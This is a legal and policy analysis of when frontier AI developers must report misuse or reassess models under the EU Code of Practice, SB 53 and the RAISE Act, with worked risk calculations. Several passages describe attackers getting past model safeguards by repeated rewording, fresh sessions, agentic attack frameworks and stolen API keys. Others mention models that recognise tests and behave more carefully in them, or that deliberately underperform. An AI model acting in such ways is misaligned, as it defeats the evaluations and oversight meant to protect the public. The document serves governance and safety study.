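Critical harm meant death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. As in the present law, it had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or criminal conduct by a model acting without meaningful human intervention. An event only had to be evidence that such a harm had become more likely; it did not have to meet this definition itself. A cyberattack directed by people could therefore qualify as an incident by showing what the model was close to being able to do alone.

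The espionage campaign fits the fourth kind of event and probably the third, because the group used a model for purposes its developer prohibited and got past its safeguards. A model that can do 80 to 90% of the work of an intrusion is also evidence that a fully autonomous attack is getting closer. Anthropic would have struggled to argue that it did not need to report the campaign. The extortion case would probably have qualified for similar reasons. The Mexican case is more doubtful, since the evidence had to show an *increased* risk, and by early 2026 Anthropic already knew that criminals could use its models in this way.

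The definition would have mattered most for attempts that a developer blocked after the model had given some help. Suppose a user gets past a filter and obtains expert advice on one step in making a pathogen before a second safeguard stops the conversation. Nobody is hurt, so the present statutes require no report. Under the 2025 text, the first filter's failure could well have counted as critical, and it would have shown that the danger was greater than the developer had thought. A request that the model refused would normally not have counted as an incident, because a working safeguard is not evidence of increased risk.

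Two phrases were ambiguous. "Malicious use" appears in a list about model weights, so it may not have covered criminals who use a model through an ordinary account. "Unauthorised use" could have meant any use that breached the developer's terms, or only use by people with no right of access, such as someone with a stolen password. On the narrower reading, the espionage group's use would have been reportable only as a failure of controls.

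The text would probably not have covered all the misuse its sponsor had in mind. The New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate* supported the bill with examples of American models used for citizen surveillance in China, scams originating in Cambodia and a "global cybercrime network". Surveillance and ordinary scams are serious, but it is hard to see how they show an increased risk of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damages.

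### Whether New York was right to drop it

The 2026 amendment replaced this definition with California's. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* reported that California's lawmakers had narrowed a provision on reporting hacks to cases of physical harm, while New York's bill covered events with only the potential for serious harm. The amendment removed most of New York's duty to report misuse, though Hochul's memo described the changes as "clarifications".

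One argument for the change is that developers need to know what they must report. Companies had 72 hours to judge whether there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk", and a wrong judgement could bring a penalty of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure, there is still no settled definition of a reportable incident. This counts against vague wording generally, and the replacement is also vague in places, with terms such as "meaningful" oversight and "materially increased" risk. The casualty threshold is its clearest part, mainly because almost no incident reaches it.

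Another concern was that writing reports would distract a company while it was responding to an attack. Mowshowitz's *RTFB the RAISE Act* (2025) answered this with a two-sentence sample report. The act's 2025 text required only a date, the reason the event qualified and a short, plain statement. Even with legal review, this seems unlikely to have slowed down a company with billions in revenue.

A more serious worry is that developers have a reason to monitor less carefully if every failure they find creates a duty to report and a possible penalty. But the same objection applies to most safety reporting, and there are ways to reduce the risk. GovAI proposes trial safe-harbour arrangements that would reward candid, early reports.

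The amendment also made two improvements. It extended the reporting duty to frontier developers below the revenue threshold, although the penalties still apply only to large developers. And it exempts incident reports from the state's freedom-of-information law (New York State Senate, 2026), which the 2025 text did not specifically do. The exemption matters for misuse because a report might explain how someone got past a safeguard. But lawmakers could have made both changes and kept the old definition.

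The main argument against dropping the definition is that the state loses early warnings. If a cyberattack kills more than 50 people, New York officials will hear about it without a report from the developer. They are much less likely to hear that a model helped with part of a biological weapon before a filter stopped it, which would be useful to know while there was still time to act. The 2025 article *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* counts near misses as incidents and lists identifying new risks and evaluating safeguards among the uses of reports. New York's amended findings also state that reporting should inform the authorities of "ongoing and emerging risks", a purpose that the new definition hardly serves.

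On balance, the objections justified a clearer definition and smaller penalties, but lawmakers went too far in removing almost all reporting of misuse before a catastrophe. A rule limited to failures of important safeguards against weapons and major cyberattacks would have met most of the objections. In Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, a supporter of a federal incident database suggests another compromise, with mandatory reports for deaths, infrastructure disruption and weapons threats, and voluntary reports for near misses. However, companies can leave their most embarrassing failures out of voluntary reports.

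New York may be able to restore part of the repealed reporting duty by regulation. The office that receives incident reports can consider additional reporting requirements, so it might require large developers to submit regular figures on serious misuse. A developer could object that the office cannot bring back a duty that the legislature had just repealed. That objection would be strong if the office copied the old definition, but weaker if it required only a periodic summary. From 2028 the office must also publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the statute.

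California has less room to adjust its definition of a critical safety incident. Its Department of Technology must make yearly recommendations on updating three of SB 53's other definitions, starting by 1 January 2027, but all three concern which models and companies the law covers.

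## Whether detected misuse obliges a new assessment

A developer may learn from a case of misuse that its risk assessment was wrong, even if it does not have to report the case. Under the Code, that discovery can oblige a signatory to reassess the model, but none of the five example grounds in Measure 7.6 mentions misuse. The duty therefore has to come from an example that the misuse happens to satisfy, or from the general test of whether the justification for accepting the risks "has been materially undermined". In California and New York, whether the developer must reassess depends on what it has promised in its framework.

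### Monitoring for misuse after release

Measure 3.5 requires signatories to monitor a model for as long as it is on the market, mainly to find out whether a systemic risk may have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. A signatory that sells products built on its own model must also monitor the model in those products.

Samwald and colleagues give eleven examples of monitoring methods, and at least four of them could reveal misuse:

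- collecting information about breaches of the model's use restrictions and any incidents that follow;
- searching software repositories, known malware, public forums and social media for patterns of use;
- analysing records of the model's inputs and outputs in ways that protect privacy;
- paying outsiders to find flaws.

Signatories must take these methods into account, but they do not have to use every one. Still, a company that sells access through customer accounts would find it hard to justify ignoring breaches of its own terms, because it already holds the records. A developer that lets people download its model cannot see their requests, so it has to rely more on evidence from malware, forums and victims' reports.

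Evidence of weak safeguards can also come from researchers. Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes assessment after deployment as comparing real-world outcomes with earlier risk analyses. To make this comparison, a developer needs a record of what it originally expected. The Code provides for this record by requiring the Model Report to describe the expected use of the model and explain the assumptions behind it. Linking an outcome to a particular model is often harder. A developer could embed identifiable patterns in its model's outputs, which might later show whether the model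 wrote a piece of malware, but the paper calls for more research on how to standardise such tools.

### How misuse can become a ground

One ground for a new assessment is a material change in the model's use, the third example in Measure 7.6. The Code's glossary defines "use" as use by the signatory "or other actors", so it includes use by criminals. A change can be material even if it involves very few people. For example, if 50 of a model's 100 million users are criminals running automated attacks on hospitals, they barely affect its average use, but they greatly affect the risk if the developer had assumed that nobody would do this.

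Misuse can also be a near miss, but the term is best read as requiring that harm was a realistic possibility when something prevented it. Read literally, the Code's definition might include every refused request for help with a nerve agent, since a death could have followed if the model had answered. Large developers probably refuse such requests every day, so they would always have grounds to reassess. Under the narrower reading, it is a near miss if a user gets past the safeguards, obtains working instructions and fails only for lack of laboratory equipment. If a second filter catches what the first one missed, the classification depends on whether the developer had expected to need the second filter so often.

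Weakened safeguards can oblige a signatory to reassess a model, even though Measure 7.6 does not list them. The Model Report must compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have brought out everything the model can do, so the assessment includes a judgement about how much the safeguards reduce risk. If misuse shows that they reduce it much less than the assessment assumed, the last example in Measure 7.6 applies, which covers developments that for any reason suggest the assessment is "materially inaccurate".

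The same example covers a rise in the number of attackers. An appendix to the Code lists the "potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors" among the sources of systemic risk, so a signatory that badly underestimated them has an inaccurate assessment even if its safeguards work as well as it thought. This route is the broadest and usually the easiest to apply, because the signatory does not have to decide whether an attack was a near miss or whether the model's overall use has changed.

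### How much misuse is enough

Three points show that detected misuse can be a ground for updating the Model Report, but not that it always is. Signatories collect information about breaches partly to decide whether the Model Report needs an update, which would be pointless if breaches could never require one. The grounds listed in Measure 7.6 are only examples, so the absence of misuse from the list proves little. The recitals also call for a purposive interpretation focused on assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

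A developer also has reasonable arguments for declining to do a new assessment. The drafters clearly had misuse in mind when they wrote Measure 3.5, yet they left it out of Measure 7.6. An assessment of cyber or biological risk already assumes that some people will try to misuse the model, so detecting misuse may only confirm that assumption. Much misuse, such as writing romance scams, may be unrelated to the systemic risks the developer identified. Under the recitals, signatories need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

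These are good reasons not to reassess in particular cases, but they do not justify a policy of reassessing only when misuse causes reportable harm. The test in Measure 7.6 concerns the developer's justification, and the developer can discover that it was wrong before anyone is hurt.

The better view is that detected misuse is a ground for a new assessment only when it contradicts something the signatory's own justification relied on, by more than the safety margin allows. The threshold therefore varies by signatory. A single case can be enough if the signatory relied on nobody being able to get past its filter, whereas a signatory that predicted 12,000 cases and explained why the risk was still acceptable may not need a new assessment after 10,000. Below the threshold, the signatory can use the lighter, continuous checks in Measure 1.2 and investigate anything unusual.

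Misuse that disproves an important assumption is a ground for a new assessment, but detected misuse is not clearly a ground in itself. A signatory with vague assumptions will find it easier to decline to reassess, because vague assumptions are harder for evidence to contradict.

### A worked example

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could express such assumptions in numbers. They estimate the yearly harm from misuse as

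*R* = *a* × *D* × *P*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* is the expected damage from each success, and *P* is the average chance that an attempt succeeds. *P* depends on how much time attackers are willing to spend and how much of it they lose trying to get around the safeguards. The developer subtracts the harm that would occur without the model, and keeps the result below a threshold.

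A simpler invented example can show when the Code's test is met. Suppose a developer makes three assumptions about cyberattacks in its Model Report:

1. People with the skill to carry out a major attack will make 500 dangerous requests a year.
2. The safeguards will stop 99% of them.
3. Of the requests that the model answers, 2% will lead to a major attack that would not otherwise have happened.

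The expected number of major attacks is 500 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.1 a year, or one every ten years. Under the developer's framework, anything above 0.5 a year is unacceptable. To leave a safety margin, the developer accepts the risk only if its estimate is 0.25 or lower.

In the first four months after release, monitoring finds 500 dangerous requests. The model answered 20 of them, so the safeguards are stopping 96%. At that pace, there will be 1,500 dangerous requests a year.

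| Situation | Requests per year | Share stopped | Requests answered | Expected major attacks per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original assessment | 500 | 99% | 5 | 0.1 |
| Weaker safeguards only | 500 | 96% | 20 | 0.4 |
| More requests only | 1,500 | 99% | 15 | 0.3 |
| Both changes | 1,500 | 96% | 60 | 1.2 |

A fall from 99% to 96% quadruples the share of requests that get through. The number of requests has also tripled, so the expected number of attacks is 12 times the original estimate and almost five times the highest number the developer can accept. The developer clearly has to reassess.

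The justification fails well before that point. If 2% of answered requests lead to an attack, an estimate of 0.25 corresponds to 12.5 answered requests a year. If requests stay at 500 a year, the safeguards have to stop at least 97.5% of them. If the safeguards keep stopping 99%, the developer can tolerate up to 1,250 requests a year.

A developer should reassess once its estimate is clearly above 0.25. Measure 4.1 requires a signatory to include a safety margin whenever it decides that a risk is acceptable, so a developer with an estimate of 0.3 or 0.4 could not make that decision today, even if it objects that the margin exists to absorb this kind of surprise. If the reassessment confirms that the risk is above 0.25, the developer also has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, even if the estimate is still below 0.5.

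Repairing the safeguards may not be enough. If the developer gets them back to stopping 99% of requests but the requests keep coming at the new rate, the estimate is still 0.3. The safeguards would have to stop about 99.2% of requests to return the estimate to an acceptable level. A company that checked only whether its filter was working as well as before would miss that the estimate was still too high.

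The evidence also takes time to build up. Suppose that in the first month the developer had found 125 requests, three of which the model answered. If the safeguards stopped 99% of requests and each request was independent, there would be a 13% chance of at least three getting through, so this would be only weak evidence of a problem. The chance of at least 20 out of 500 getting through is less than one in a million. The developer would notice the rise in requests sooner, because it had expected only about 42 a month, but one unusually busy group might explain the rise. After one month the developer should investigate further, and by the fourth it has no good reason to put off reassessment.

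These calculations are only as reliable as the monitoring and guesses behind them. Monitoring may have missed some of the requests that got past the filter, in which case the safeguards are even weaker than they look. The 2% figure is also little more than expert judgement. It gives a final estimate of 1.2 attacks a year, but 0.5% would give 0.3 and 5% would give 3. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, but consider it generally more helpful than no model. The developer still cannot avoid reassessment by choosing a lower figure after the fact, because re-estimating the risk is part of reassessment.

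The share of requests that safeguards block is also a poor measure of protection against people who keep trying. If each rewording of a request had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 rewordings would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. At 4%, the chance would be 98%. Real attempts are not independent, and the developer may ban the account long before the hundredth attempt. Clymer and colleagues therefore measure how long skilled testers need to get around the safeguards, and add time for the accounts they would have lost to bans.

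They also consider how quickly a developer must respond. In one of their simulations, the safeguards suddenly fail completely, and the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold because attackers need time to finish their attacks. A developer that corrects the problem within a month is therefore in time. The delay would be much shorter for an attack that takes only days to prepare. Since a reassessment may take a month or more, a signatory facing such an attack should tighten its safeguards before finishing the assessment.

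### The same facts in California and New York

Suppose the same thing happens to a large frontier developer in 2027, when both American statutes are in force. It has nothing to report, because no one has suffered any harm yet. Neither statute directly requires it to reassess the model, so the outcome depends on the wording of its framework:

- If the framework says the company will repeat its cyber assessment whenever the safeguards stop fewer than 98% of dangerous requests, it must do so, because both statutes require it to comply with its framework.
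- If the framework promises only to monitor misuse and strengthen safeguards where appropriate, the company can improve the filter and leave the assessment as it is.
- If the framework does not cover misuse after release, the finding may have no consequences under either statute.

The required contents of a framework do not clearly rule out the last of these. SB 53 requires thresholds for identifying dangerous *capabilities*, and the model's capabilities have not changed in this example. Developers must describe how they review whether their safeguards are adequate, but this review is part of a decision to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. They must also describe "any criteria that trigger updates", but this refers to updates of the framework, and "any" suggests that a company may have no such criteria. The RAISE Act requires the description to be "in detail", so a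 short, general passage is riskier there, but it does not add misuse to the list of subjects.

A promise to reassess catastrophic risk might not cover every attack in the example either. An attack that people closely supervise probably falls outside the definition, as does one that causes $200 million in damage. If people closely supervised half of the 1.2 attacks expected each year, at most 0.6 would count as catastrophic risk, and fewer after excluding those below the damage threshold. With the same monitoring data, the company could therefore be well above its limit in Europe and below a similar limit in California.

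After the fourth month, the company could not keep telling the public that its safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests, because that would violate the ban on misleading statements. But it could correct the figure without doing a new assessment.

### Whether attacks across the industry are evidence about one model

The evidence discussed so far comes from a developer's own monitoring, but governments and security companies also publish evidence about AI misuse in general, often without naming a model. On 24 November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a post on attacks by AI agents, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI models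 through the stages of an intrusion and that were originally meant for testing a company's own defences. The NCSC said attackers combined these programs with cheap open models or with access to commercial models from illegal resellers.

The rise was recent. As late as 22 September, Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that there had been no rise in attacks comparable to that year's record number of software patches. A developer that assumed a steady number of attackers in an assessment finished in mid-September might have had reason to doubt that assumption within ten weeks.

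Under the Code, signatories should use this kind of information. Measure 3.1 calls it "model-independent information" and lists incident databases, market analyses and forecasts among the possible sources. In the worked example, the NCSC's findings bear mainly on the first assumption, the number of dangerous requests. They don't directly show how well any one company's safeguards work. The accounts of the findings published so far also give no figure for the rise, so a developer cannot use them to calculate a replacement for its 500 requests.

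The rise might not affect a particular hosted model, because attackers may be using other models. Vehent (2026), in *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, examined campaigns using Artex, the framework the NCSC identified as the most prominent. Seven South Korean financial institutions had disclosed breaches in late September and early October. The attackers mainly ran a DeepSeek model with downloadable weights and used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in supporting roles. Vehent points out that a provider can close an attacker's account only if the attacker is a customer.

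In CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike says older open models are good enough for attackers because their safeguards are easy to overcome, and an attacker who gets a refusal can start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked the model to find a way in, and the agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes. This suggests another reason to revisit the example's assumptions, since the developer counted only requests from people with the skill to carry out a major attack, and less skilled people may be able to do the same with these tools. The NCSC was more restrained. It said the tools offered nothing that a typical attacker could not already obtain, and that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses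 faster and more persistently.

A developer might even argue that the spread of capable open models reduces the risk from its own model. Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that would happen anyway, so a hosted model adds less risk if attackers can get the same help from DeepSeek. The argument fits the Code, which concerns risks "stemming from the model". But it works only if the open model is an adequate substitute, which is doubtful when the hosted model is much better at finding vulnerabilities. The argument also changes the third assumption in the example, so a developer that wants to use it has to redo that part of the assessment.

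Hosted models are also vulnerable to these attacks. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that an autonomous hacking tool sold on criminal forums runs on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. Requests made with a stolen key appear to come from the legitimate customer, so a developer that judges risk mainly by who its customers are could miss them.

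General reports of rising misuse should therefore prompt a signatory to check its own records, but they do not usually oblige it to do a full assessment. The signatory can search for the traffic these tools produce, which the NCSC describes as noisy and easy for defenders to detect, although it may be less obvious to the provider. If the search finds no increase, the signatory can record the result and keep its assessment. An increase would be evidence about its own model. A signatory that does not search will struggle to claim that it had no reasonable grounds to reassess, since the NCSC's warning was public.

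The position is different when investigators have named a company's model. xAI, which makes Grok, has signed the safety chapter. If Vehent is right about the Korean attacks and Article 55 covers Grok 4.6, xAI has specific evidence of misuse to compare with its assessment. It may find that it had predicted this kind of use and that Grok's part was minor. Other signatories may also have to consider the attacks, because Measure 7.6 covers incidents involving similar models.

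General evidence matters most for developers that release model weights, because they have no customer records to check and cannot repair the safeguards on copies people have already downloaded. A public report of more attacks using open models may be the best evidence a signatory that releases weights will get, and the signatory would need a good reason to conclude that its own model was not involved.

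## New research and better tests

A developer can learn from outside research that it assessed its model badly, even if it hasn't changed the model, detected any misuse or heard of any incident. Under the Code, that discovery can be grounds for reassessment. SB 53 and the RAISE Act address new research less directly, through the yearly review of the framework, a duty to describe how the company uses standards, and the ban on misleading statements.

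### Tests that no longer predict behaviour

The relevant ground, the fifth example in Measure 7.6, covers developments that materially undermine the external validity of a developer's evaluations, materially improve the state of the art of evaluation methods, or suggest "for other reasons" that the assessment is materially inaccurate.

An evaluation has external validity if its results are a reliable enough guide to how the model behaves outside the test. According to the glossary by Samwald and colleagues, a signatory can show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how varied it is. Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 simulated office tasks, and researchers later find that it recognises simulations and is more careful in them. The results are still accurate, but they are now a poor guide to how the model treats customers. Anthropic's *Risk Report*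 (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

Some flaws, such as test answers leaking into the training data, affect the test result itself. The Code calls these problems of internal validity. Measure 7.6 doesn't mention internal validity, but a serious flaw of this kind falls under "other reasons".

The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology "that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the best available. A new test can therefore advance the state of the art before any developer has adopted it, so a signatory cannot wait for its competitors to adopt it first. But the improvement must be material, so a benchmark that only repeats existing measurements is not enough.

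Read literally, the rule makes a materially better method a ground for reassessment even if nobody knows whether it would change the result for a particular model. The developer can't know whether its old result holds until it tries the better method. It can also reuse the parts of the assessment that the method does not affect, so the rule is less harsh than it may seem given how often researchers publish new evaluation methods.

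### What signatories must look for

Measure 3.1 requires signatories to gather "model-independent information", which means general data and research that can help assess several models. Besides the market analyses and incident databases mentioned earlier, its examples include literature reviews, expert interviews, surveys of the public and checks for tampering in training data. Signatories can decide how widely and deeply to search based on the risk, but they must use the findings when they design their evaluations.

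Measure 2.1 gives some warnings a special status. When signatories identify a model's risks, they must take into account any relevant information from three sources:

- the AI Office;
- the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts, which advises the AI Office;
- other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose, such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that study and test AI models.

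This applies whether the source contacts the signatory directly or publishes the information. A university or a nonprofit such as METR does not have this status unless the AI Office endorses it, so a signatory has to find that organization's work through an ordinary literature search. Signatories do not have to agree with an official warning, but they would need a reason for disregarding it.

Neither measure clearly requires signatories to follow new research between full assessments, because both describe steps in a full assessment. Of the continuous duties, post-market monitoring comes closest to requiring this, but it gathers information about the model and its effects, which may not include a new way of testing models in general. A signatory could therefore say that it was unaware of a new technique until its next full assessment. The Code's recitals call for continuous assessment that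 keeps up with emerging capabilities, so this is a poor excuse for missing a widely discussed result, though a better one for missing an obscure paper.

### A better way to draw out a model's abilities

"Elicitation" is technical work to bring out everything a model can do, for example by giving it better instructions, access to tools or more attempts. Once a new elicitation technique is available, an old test score can understate what the model can do.

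Suppose a model solves 30 out of 100 hacking tasks before release. The next risk tier starts at 50, and the developer leaves a safety margin by accepting the risk only if the score is 40 or lower. Researchers then publish a program that lets several copies of a model divide up an attack and check each other's work. The program raises the scores of comparable models by about half. The developer's own model would probably now solve about 45 tasks, so the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its justification no longer holds. As in the earlier misuse example, the safety margin does not change this, because the developer could not accept a score of 45 if it were deciding today. If the program raised scores by only a tenth, the expected score would be 33, and the improvement would probably not be material.

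The case is harder if the program uses $50,000 worth of computation for each task, which a government can afford but most criminals cannot. The Code's definition of elicitation refers to the abilities that people can "likely" attain, so a signatory could disregard a technique that no plausible attacker would pay for. It would then have to monitor the price, because the cost of running models often falls quickly. Similarly, a technique that requires retraining the model matters at once if anyone can download the weights. For a hosted model, it matters mainly if someone steals the weights or the developer lets customers fine-tune the model.

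### A finding about another company's model

Incidents involving a similar model are a separate ground under Measure 7.6, but researchers can also find a problem in a competitor's model before it causes an incident, such as the model deliberately doing badly on biology tests. Signatories must consider information about similar models when they identify risks, and the phrase "for other reasons" is broad enough to make such a finding a ground for reassessment.

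How much a finding about a competitor's model shows about the signatory's own model depends on why the competitor's model behaves this way. The finding is strong evidence if the cause is a training method that both companies use, but weak evidence if the cause is a mistake in the competitor's own data. The signatory often won't know the cause, because companies keep their training methods secret. The sensible response is to run the researchers' test on its own model as one of the lighter checks, and to reassess if the same behaviour appears.

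Findings about safeguards are less transferable. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, an automated filter. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the personal blog ai.rud.is, the company retroactively changed its rating for one category of chemical and biological risk as a result. Such a discovery suggests that an earlier Anthropic assessment was inaccurate. Other signatories have their own filters, so they have reason to check them for similar gaps but not yet to reassess their models.

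### A strong open-weight release

A powerful open-weight model, which anyone can download, may reduce the risk that a hosted model adds, but it can also increase that risk. Suppose a developer's hosted model is good at solving problems in laboratory work, and the developer accepted its biological risk partly because no available model could help an amateur with the earlier step of designing a pathogen. If a new open-weight model can help with that step, an amateur can use the two models together. The hosted model has not changed, but an assumption behind its assessment is now false, so the developer has to redo the assessment. An open-weight release that is no better than existing ones at anything dangerous would not have this effect.

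The release may also exempt a signatory from protecting its own model's weights from theft. Commitment 6 of the Code requires this protection unless the model's capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that people can download. The Code does not explain how to compare models with different strengths. If the hosted model is worse at programming but better at biology, stealing it could still give thieves dangerous capabilities. This exemption should therefore apply only if the downloadable model is more capable in every area relevant to the risks. The exemption does not change the rules on reassessment.

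### Standards and yearly reviews in the American statutes

Under SB 53 and the RAISE Act, large developers must describe how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. This wording is much closer to the Code's definition of best practice than to its definition of the state of the art. Under the Code, a technique from a single university paper can be grounds for reassessment as soon as it appears. The two state laws don't cover the same technique until a standards body adopts it or most of the industry accepts it. Even then, a developer only has to describe how its framework incorporates the technique, which it might do by promising to use it on future models.

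The yearly framework review is just as indirect. If a company reviews its framework in January and a much better test appears in February, the company can wait until the next January to consider it. The company can then add the test to its procedures without running it on models already released.

New York's 2025 text was somewhat stricter, because the annual review also had to account for changes in industry best practices. That requirement would have mattered more here than the repealed reference to changes in capabilities, because a new elicitation technique reveals an ability the model already had, and it is doubtful whether that counts as a change in capabilities. Best practices now appear only among the subjects the framework must cover.

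### Whether a developer must correct an outdated claim

The ban on misleading statements might go further and require a company to correct an old report, if leaving the report on a website counts as repeating its claims. Suppose a company claims in its transparency report that a model cannot carry out a major cyberattack without human help, and a better test later shows that it can. The argument for requiring a correction is that people still read the report and assume it is accurate. Once the company knows about the new test, it can no longer rely on the good-faith exception.

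The main weakness of this argument is that "make" normally refers to a single act. The exception is also in the past tense. It applies to a statement that *was* made in good faith and *was* reasonable, which points to the day of publication. The California Legislature also made corrections to incident reports optional.

A US federal appeals court dealt with a similar question in a securities case, *Stransky v. Cummins Engine* (1995). It recognised a duty to correct a historical statement that was false when the company made it, even if the company discovered this only later, but rejected a duty to update a projection that later events had made untrue. If a court applied the same distinction to SB 53, the developer would have to correct its claim about cyberattacks, because the model already had the ability when the report came out, but not a forecast of risk that was sound until someone released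 a powerful open-weight model. However, the securities rule protects investors, and courts need not extend it to AI safety.

A company therefore probably does not have to correct a report that carries a date just because new research has superseded it. An undated web page that describes the model's risks in the present tense is riskier for the company, because readers will take it as the company's current view. The outcome is also less certain in California than in New York, because California requires its act to be construed liberally.

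In practice, a company that releases models every few weeks will soon have to make a new statement, in another transparency report or in answer to a journalist or legislator. It can drop the old claim, but to publish a new risk estimate it needs evidence, and getting that may well mean redoing part of the assessment.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic's August report, which covered February to July 2026, included a section on using AI to automate AI research. The concern is that research could speed up so much that people lose track of what is happening. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk.

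Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for this risk. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that one way to meet it is for the company to observe or expect progress at twice the normal pace, with AI plausibly accounting for a substantial part of the increase. The threshold is an early warning, so the company can meet it while the risk is still acceptable.

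The public version of the August report said that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet by a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Another difficulty, noted by ai.rud.is, was that Anthropic's best task-based tests for this risk had saturated. Models scored so close to the maximum that the tests could hardly distinguish between them.

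METR had access to the private version and published its conclusions on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private version's figures. According to Zinner, METR thought the public version understated the acceleration, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

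The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used later data and more evidence, and most of the team concluded that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3. The main benchmark analysis gave 1.9, but other assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR also estimated, again subjectively, that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the increase by October. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concluded from the public evidence that Anthropic had crossed the threshold (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*).

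Anthropic changed its position in stages, mostly in the prospectus for its stock market listing:

- On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.
- On 2 November it added that this had already happened in the past, and said that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.
- On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

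Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The clearest correction appeared in the prospectus, perhaps because companies can be liable for misleading investors there. It is unclear how much METR's review contributed to the change. Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) that on 30 November Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development.

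Under the Code, METR's review alone probably did not oblige Anthropic to reassess the July models. That duty depends on whether the reasons for accepting the models' risks still held, and METR agreed that those risks were low. The review would be enough if Anthropic had relied in a Model Report on the speed-up being clearly below two, or had named the threshold as a condition that would void its justification. In that case, Anthropic could not treat 5 November as the day it became aware of the problem, because METR's calculation used figures that Anthropic already had.

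The case for updating the framework is stronger, because the framework must include the signatory's estimate of when it will have a model above the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. A signatory that expected this to take 18 months at the old pace should now expect about nine.

The published evidence gives other signatories limited help in finding out whether the same thing is happening to them. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. If the AI Office had the evidence, it could pass on a general warning under Measure 2.1, as long as it respected commercial confidentiality.

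SB 53 would not have required Anthropic to do a new assessment either. It would be difficult to argue that the August report was materially misleading, because the estimate was below two, most of the experts leaned toward the same conclusion about the threshold, and the speed of research is not itself a catastrophic risk as the statute defines it. The best argument that it was misleading is that Anthropic left its own doubts out of the public version and uses the threshold to manage catastrophic risk, and the ban also covers statements about managing that risk. Since 10 November, however, Anthropic could not reasonably repeat the August statement as its current position.

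## How company frameworks supply the triggers in California and New York

SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not directly require a large developer to reassess its model when it finds that criminals have misused it, but the developer's own framework might. Both statutes require the developer to write, publish, implement and comply with a framework, and both penalise a developer that breaks it. A commitment in the framework can therefore bind the developer almost as firmly as the statute does, but the developer decides how much to promise and can revise the framework later.

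### From a promise to a duty

METR's (2026) guide to the frontier AI laws describes the commitments in a framework as legally binding. In California, only the Attorney General can sue over a breach. The state would have to show what the company promised in its framework, that the situation described there occurred, and that the company broke its promise. It would not have to show that the model was dangerous or that anyone was harmed, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

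A vague promise makes such a case very hard to win. Suppose a developer confirms that criminals used its model in a major cyberattack. The table uses four invented framework sentences to show how the developer's duty would vary with the wording.

| Sentence in the framework | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| "We will repeat our cyber assessment within 30 days of confirming a major attack." | Finish a new assessment by a fixed date |
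| "We will review our assessments after significant misuse." | Review the old assessment, if the misuse was significant |
| "Findings about misuse inform our risk assessments." | Consider the attack in the next assessment, whenever that is |
| "We may reassess models where appropriate." | Nothing |

Only the first would be easy to enforce. Under the second, the company could argue that the attack was not "significant", or that briefly rereading the old results counted as a review. The company would break the third only by ignoring the attack altogether.

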